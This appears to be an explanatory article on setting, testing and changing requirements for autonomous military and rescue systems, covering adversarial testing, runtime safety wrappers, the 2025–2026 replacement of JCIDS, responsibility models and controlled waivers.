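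A team following this approach would look for the drone's weaknesses. It might put a volunteer dressed in grey among boulders, place the dummy where the low sun shines into the camera, or send two casualties' signals at once. Such trials find faults much faster than typical searches. But the rule of three doesn't apply to them, because the testers chose them for their difficulty and not at random.

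The proposal's main difficulty is the phrase "as hard as possible". A lazy search that finds nothing proves little, so the parties need evidence of effort. One option is to plant known faults in a test copy of the software. Suppose an independent team finds 16 of 20 planted faults, and also eight that nobody knew about. If the planted faults were about as hard to find as the real ones, the team finds roughly 80% of faults. The software therefore probably had about ten real faults, of which about two remain. If the team had found only four of the planted faults and no real ones, that would have been weak evidence that the software had no real faults.

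Changes in test results over time are also useful evidence. In earlier work, Tate, Sparrow and colleagues argued that sufficient evidence might have to include a system's entire test history. If equally determined testers find 40 faults in the first month, 12 in the second and one in the third, the decline provides assurance you couldn't get from a single pass at the end.

Any drone will fail if its attackers can send it into a hurricane, so the parties must agree on which conditions count. They also need to limit the cost, since Tate and Sparrow admit that the length and scope of this kind of testing are unpredictable. The service could give an independent team 30 days and a fixed budget, then add every failure the team finds to the assurance case as a challenge that the builder has to answer. The builder would still write the case but would no longer choose all of the challenges.

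### What the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook recommends

The Department of Defense's advisory guidebook includes assurance cases and adversarial testing among its methods. It recommends that requirements state what a system should do, and specify how only when the method really matters. It also recommends defining which decisions the machine will make, recording the assumed operating constraints, and using measurable goals "whenever possible". The department accepts that some qualitative goals may be difficult to quantify.

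One way to judge such goals is to use standards that already apply to people. For example, the rescue service may have an assessment for search dogs and their handlers that its assessors know how to apply. The department cautions that suitable standards don't always exist, and that some need expert interpretation, which can make judgments less consistent. Its tools for this method were still in development when it published the guidebook.

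The department describes a shift from passing or failing a system on each requirement to task-based certification, which assesses whether the system can perform whole tasks in realistic scenarios. Testers break a task into smaller ones, set measures such as accuracy, time and safety, and certify the system for limited operations first. The rescue drone might qualify for open hillsides in daylight, then for woodland, and later for night searches. If it performs badly in woodland, the service can withhold that certificate and still use the drone on hillsides. The department acknowledges that assessing tasks that involve complex decisions can be subjective, so the service would still need clear criteria and a check on how far its assessors agree.

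**Runtime assurance** limits the harm that a bad decision can do. A separate, predictable program, called a "wrapper", monitors the autonomous system while it operates and can bring it to a safe state if it detects unsafe or abnormal behaviour. For the drone, the wrapper might take over whenever the planning software is about to fly within 10 metres of a person or use the battery charge needed to get home. The wrapper checks only what the drone does, so it can supervise a planner that nobody fully understands. Testers can then try more difficult situations with less risk of a crash.

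The wrapper needs testing too, and it uses computing power that the drone may need for other work. According to the department, defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. A distance of 10 metres is simple to write down, but the safe distance may depend on wind, speed, slope and whether the person below is on a ledge.

Runtime assurance is therefore best suited to negative requirements, such as not flying close to people. It can't show that the drone chose a sensible place to search. A drone could stay within its safety limits all season without finding anyone, so the rescue service would still need its search leaders to judge whether the drone supported the team well.

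## Who sets the requirements, and when may they change?

Contracts work best when the requirements stay fixed, because the builder bases its price on them and has a reason to ask for more money each time they change. But the buyer of an autonomous system often can't know, when signing the contract, how people and the machine should share the work.

Suppose the mountain rescue service signs a contract under which the drone's operator confirms every alert. In the first trials, the operator is also answering the radio and confirms alerts late. The team tries other arrangements and finds that searches go best when the drone flies back for a second photograph and sends it to a rescuer on the hillside. That requires new flight software, a display that rescuers can read on a phone in sunlight, and more training. The builder's price didn't include any of this, so it can fairly charge extra. If the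 service refuses to pay, it gets the drone it ordered but has to search in a less effective way.

### Experiments that run past the deadline

Tate and Sparrow trace the conflict to the lack of an engineering theory for autonomous systems, which also makes these systems hard to test. Because nobody can calculate how a design will perform, developers have to build it, try it and change it. Early autopilots also needed trial and error. Engineers found it fairly easy to make a machine hold a course and altitude, but much harder to work out how pilots and autopilots could cooperate without occasionally crashing.

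American defence programmes are supposed to finish this kind of discovery by Milestone B, the decision to begin engineering development. Until then a programme matures its technology without a fixed deadline, and afterwards it develops a product to a budget and a schedule. Tate and Sparrow argue that autonomy pushes experimentation well past Milestone B, into a phase whose managers and testers are poorly equipped for it. Cost estimators allow for fixing faults in a settled design but not for repeated redesign, so Tate and Sparrow expect standard estimates to always be too low.

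Such work is hard to schedule because the number of redesigns is uncertain. In a simple model where each redesign takes four months and has a 40% chance of working well enough, a schedule that allows for only one will be too short 60% of the time. The team needs 2.5 redesigns on average, or ten months, but has a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of needing more than four, which would take at least 20 months.

Engineers may find the cause of a failure and still not know what to change. For example, a system's reasoning software might draw wrong conclusions from its perception software's output, even though both meet their original specifications. Engineers then have to rewrite one of those specifications.

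The concept of operations also becomes part of the design, because a machine that shares a task with people must have the division of labour built into it. Tate and Sparrow therefore want users involved from the early stages of development. But a program manager, who is responsible for cost, schedule and performance, traditionally has no authority over the concept of operations or the users' training. In the rescue example, the manager can order new flight software, but only the head of the service can tell rescuers to confirm alerts while they climb.

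The deadline is even earlier for weapons. Under the 2017 version of DoD's directive on autonomy in weapons, senior officials had to confirm, before formal development began, that the design let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If trials determine how people and machine share the work, those officials had to certify the arrangement before anyone had tried it.

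### What replaced JCIDS

For 22 years, the Pentagon set major requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* describes the usual sequence:

1. A sponsor, often one of the armed services, described a gap in an Initial Capabilities Document, in terms of the mission and not of any particular system.
2. After comparing possible solutions, the sponsor drafted a Capability Development Document with performance figures for the chosen one, and updated it as prototypes produced results.
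3. A council validated that document before the programme invited bids for engineering development. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC), made up of the services' second-in-command officers, did this for the largest programmes. The services' own councils handled most of the others.
4. The programme copied the most important figures word for word into the baseline that officials approved at Milestone B.
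5. The sponsor updated the document after the main design review, and the council validated it again before production.

Requirements could change under JCIDS. In the largest programmes, a Configuration Steering Board reviewed every change, and managers were expected to propose dropping or relaxing requirements to save money and to explain how this would affect operations. But the timing suited autonomy badly, because the main validation came just before the phase in which Tate and Sparrow expect developers to discover how people and machine should work together.

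In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to dismantle JCIDS within 120 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The official text, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, is dated 7 November 2025 and uses the department's new name, the Department of War. It makes each service responsible for its own requirements and leaves the Joint Staff only the approvals that the law mandates.

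New joint instructions took effect on 15 January 2026. A slide deck on a US military health site, MHSRS's *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, compares them with the old system:

| | Under JCIDS | From January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a service's requirements | The JROC for the largest programmes, service councils for most others | The service |
| The JROC's main task | Validating documents | Ranking problems that the services share, and reviewing how programmes fit together |
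| Certifications | Mandatory | Left to the services |
| How the council decides | By consensus | By "productively adversarial" debate |

The regional and functional commands that would fight a war can also state a requirement without finding a service to sponsor it.

Part of the reform suits autonomous systems because it could let users and builders try several divisions of labour before anyone writes one into a contract. Feinberg's memo creates a body to run repeated experiments with industry on the highest-ranked problems and use the results to refine requirements. A joint board can then recommend money for promising solutions from a reserve fund, starting with the 2027 budget. But these experiments concern problems that several services share, and the memo doesn't settle who may change the concept of operations once a particular programme has signed its contract.

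It also makes requirements easier to relax. Feinberg tells the services to look for ways to give acquisition staff more freedom to trade performance for speed or lower cost, and to remove reviews that add little value. The deck lists interoperability, duplication and fit with the ranked problems as grounds for a joint review, so a service might weaken a requirement without triggering one. In the fast-track process for a current conflict, officials have 15 days to approve a need and a year to field a first version. They accept compromises in training to field it that quickly, which is risky for a system that relies on trained people to catch its errors.

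The services quickly began to act. By October 2025 the Air Force was reorganising the directorate that would take on more of the work, according to Inside Government Contracts' *JCIDS Rewired* (2025). It's too early to know whether the results are better. A service official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025) welcomed the speed but asked whether the department was "moving faster in the right direction".

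### Who is responsible at each stage

Assaad and Hepworth want engineers to view a system as a whole. They offer a way to assign responsibility that doesn't depend on any country's procurement rules. Their model has four stages: plan, design, develop and deploy, with the same three activities at every stage. They apply it to a hypothetical command-and-control system that finds threats and proposes actions to a commander. If the commander makes no decision, the system takes no further action.

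| Stage | Law, regulation and policy | People and training | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Identify what applies, and use technical standards where no rules exist | Determine what everyone needs to learn, including maintainers and designers | Forecast the risks, including delays in legal compliance |
| Design | Check each platform's rules for conflicts with the others' | Plan training for each platform and for the whole | Add each platform's technical risks |
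| Develop | Demonstrate compliance, platform by platform and together | Test the commander and operators as part of the system | Add new risks and reassess the old ones |
| Deploy | Assign long-term support and set requirements for each operating environment | Check that maintainers are qualified and training stays effective | Assess the risks of operating in each environment |

For every activity at every stage, somebody must be named as responsible, and the project must keep records of key decisions.

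The table is useful when a requirement changes, because it lists what to revisit. Suppose that in trials the commander receives 30 proposals an hour and lets half of them lapse. A developer suggests sending lapsed proposals to a deputy. The team would need to check whether the deputy has the legal authority to approve them, train the deputy, and reassess the risk that two people act on the same threat. But Assaad and Hepworth define the commander's role in the planning stage and don't explain how to reconsider it when later trials show it was wrong. Their example shows how a team could fill in the table, but it doesn't show that doing so prevents failures.

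Assaad and Hepworth adapted the model from a longer framework, with nine stages and five recurring activities, that an IEEE research group published in October 2024. The IEEE group concentrated on legal accountability, while Assaad and Hepworth wanted a more technical model. They also reworded the first activity, replacing "ethical" with "regulatory" and "concerns" with "requirements". They consider ethics essential to responsible military AI but too broad and subjective to define within their model. That makes the table easier to audit, but nobody in it is responsible for raising ethical objections. For example, forwarding lapsed proposals to a deputy could be lawful, well rehearsed and low in measured risk, and still be wrong because it treats a commander's decision to wait as a reason to ask someone else.

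### Fixing the limits and letting the rest change

A requirements document can fix some parts and leave others open. In their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) propose keeping the negative requirements fixed while the software that carries out the mission keeps improving. Their proposal is for uncrewed submarines, where communication is so slow and unreliable that an operator can't step in when the vehicle is about to do something unacceptable.

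Their recommendations on requirements are:

- **Derive prohibitions early.** Engineers write "shall not" requirements alongside the positive ones, and trace each to a hazard, a legal limit or an ethical concern. Examples include entering a restricted area or continuing a mission when the sensors have degraded.
- **Put them in the formal baseline.** A prohibition that exists only in a safety study or an operator's manual is easy to lose when the software changes.
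- **Enforce them separately.** A second program, which they call a "sidecar", blocks any action that would break a prohibition. It does much the same job as the runtime "wrapper" that DoD recommends.
- **Give the sidecar to someone else.** A separate contractor could build it, so that the people rewarded for mission performance don't control the limits.
- **Check every update.** Whenever developers retrain the mission software, testers repeat the checks against the full set of prohibitions.

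The separate contractor is the strongest idea here because it removes an incentive to loosen a limit that gets in the way of a good score. The sidecar can still fail if it depends on the same sensors as the mission software. If the sonar misses a seabed cable, neither program can detect that the vehicle is too close. The prohibitions also can't be as permanent as Fasano and Silva sometimes imply. They call them "invariant" but expect people to update them, as a new cable or a change in the law would require. Their proposal makes the process for changing the limits slower and more independent than the process for changing everything else. They haven't tried it on a real programme, and their example is a notional surveillance vehicle.

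Regulators can set the goals a system must meet without prescribing how to meet them. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has taken this approach in its code for autonomous ships, which states goals, the functions a ship needs to achieve them, and the performance expected of those functions. In 2025, IMO's safety committee agreed on a timetable in which adoption of a voluntary code was planned for May 2026. After several years of experience with that code, a mandatory one would follow by July 2030 and take effect in January 2032.

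An invented example for a cargo ship shows how a goal in this form leads to evidence:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | The ship avoids collisions |
| Function | It detects other vessels early enough to give way |
| Expected performance | It detects a 10-metre fishing boat at two nautical miles in rain |
| Evidence | Sea trials with a real boat, and simulations of heavier traffic |

A builder could replace radar with cameras, or move the lookout from the ship to a control room on shore, without anyone rewriting the goal. The builder would have to produce new evidence for the new design. The drawback is that a national authority must judge whether the evidence is good enough, and two authorities may disagree. A builder would also find it harder to price a ship before knowing what evidence the authority will accept.

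### Lowered requirements and outdated ones

If requirements can change, people may lower them to match what the builder has made. Suppose the rescue drone recognises 82 of 100 test dummies when the contract requires 90%, and the builder proposes lowering the threshold to 80%. If the parties agree, passing the test is almost no evidence that the drone is acceptable, because they chose the threshold after seeing the score. With only 100 dummies, the drone's true recognition rate could also be as low as about 73%.

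The change may affect the goal more than it appears to. If the other requirements stay the same, the chance that a search produces a correct location falls from 77% to 69%.

Accepting the weaker drone could still be sensible. Suppose the service carries out 100 searches a season and finds 60 people without a drone. The weaker drone would raise that to 69 this season, while waiting a season for the better one would raise it to 77 from next season on. If the service takes the weaker drone now, it finds nine more people in the first season. If it never upgrades, it finds eight fewer in each season after that, and by the end of the third season it has found fewer people in total than if it had waited. The service should therefore leave the 90% in the document and grant a waiver that expires after one season, because a permanent change would remove the builder's reason to improve the drone.

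Frozen requirements also do harm, particularly against an opponent. *The Pentagon Built a Faster Engine, Nobody Built the Steering*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief by a former head of the US Army's Rapid Equipping Force, describes drones whose makers can defeat a jammer with a software update in hours, while the American response takes months. A jammer that meets a two-year-old specification may be useless by the time soldiers receive it. The article gives little evidence for these timings, but the problem is the same as with the new mine in year six that no contract had listed. The writer also complains that nobody measures whether equipment in the field still works against an enemy who adapts. Without that measurement, a service could keep revising its requirements without learning whether the revisions helped.

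The case for changing a requirement is therefore strongest when the need has changed or is better understood, for example because of a new threat or a discovery about how rescuers work, and weakest when the only new fact is that the product failed.

### Controlling a change

DAU's guidance calls for the traceability record to include the reason for every change. For the drone's waiver, the entry might give the old and new thresholds, the test result, the fall from 77% to 69%, the expiry date, and who asked for it. Reading the entries together can reveal a pattern that no single entry shows, such as six waivers in a row that the builder requested after failed tests.

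**Retesting.** The directive on autonomous weapons that Tate and Sparrow quote requires testers to check that critical safety features still work after any change that follows operational testing. Any new or altered operating state must also be tested. Software can do much of the retesting. The service could run 10,000 old photographs through the drone's recognition software overnight, then repeat live trials only where results differ or people's work has changed. Tate and Sparrow admit that nobody knows in general how much retesting is enough, so the contract should at least state who pays for it.

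If rescuers join the first prototype trials, the service can discover the problem with the radio before it defines the operator's role. To allow for this, a contract can fix the goal and the safety limits, pay for a set number of trial rounds, and leave the remaining thresholds to be set after the last round. The parties should agree beforehand how they will choose those thresholds, or the builder will have an incentive to perform poorly in the trials.

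**A named person should accept the remaining risk.** Fasano and Silva give this authority to the programme manager. But a manager whose superiors judge the programme by its cost and schedule has a reason to accept risks that others will bear. Tate and Sparrow expect that people outside the programme office will have to be persuaded that catastrophic failures are rare enough. For the drone, the head of the rescue service would be a better choice, since that person sends the team out and will have to answer to the family if the drone misses someone. The signed acceptance should cover a particular software version, a stated use and the known weaknesses, so that a new version needs a new signature.
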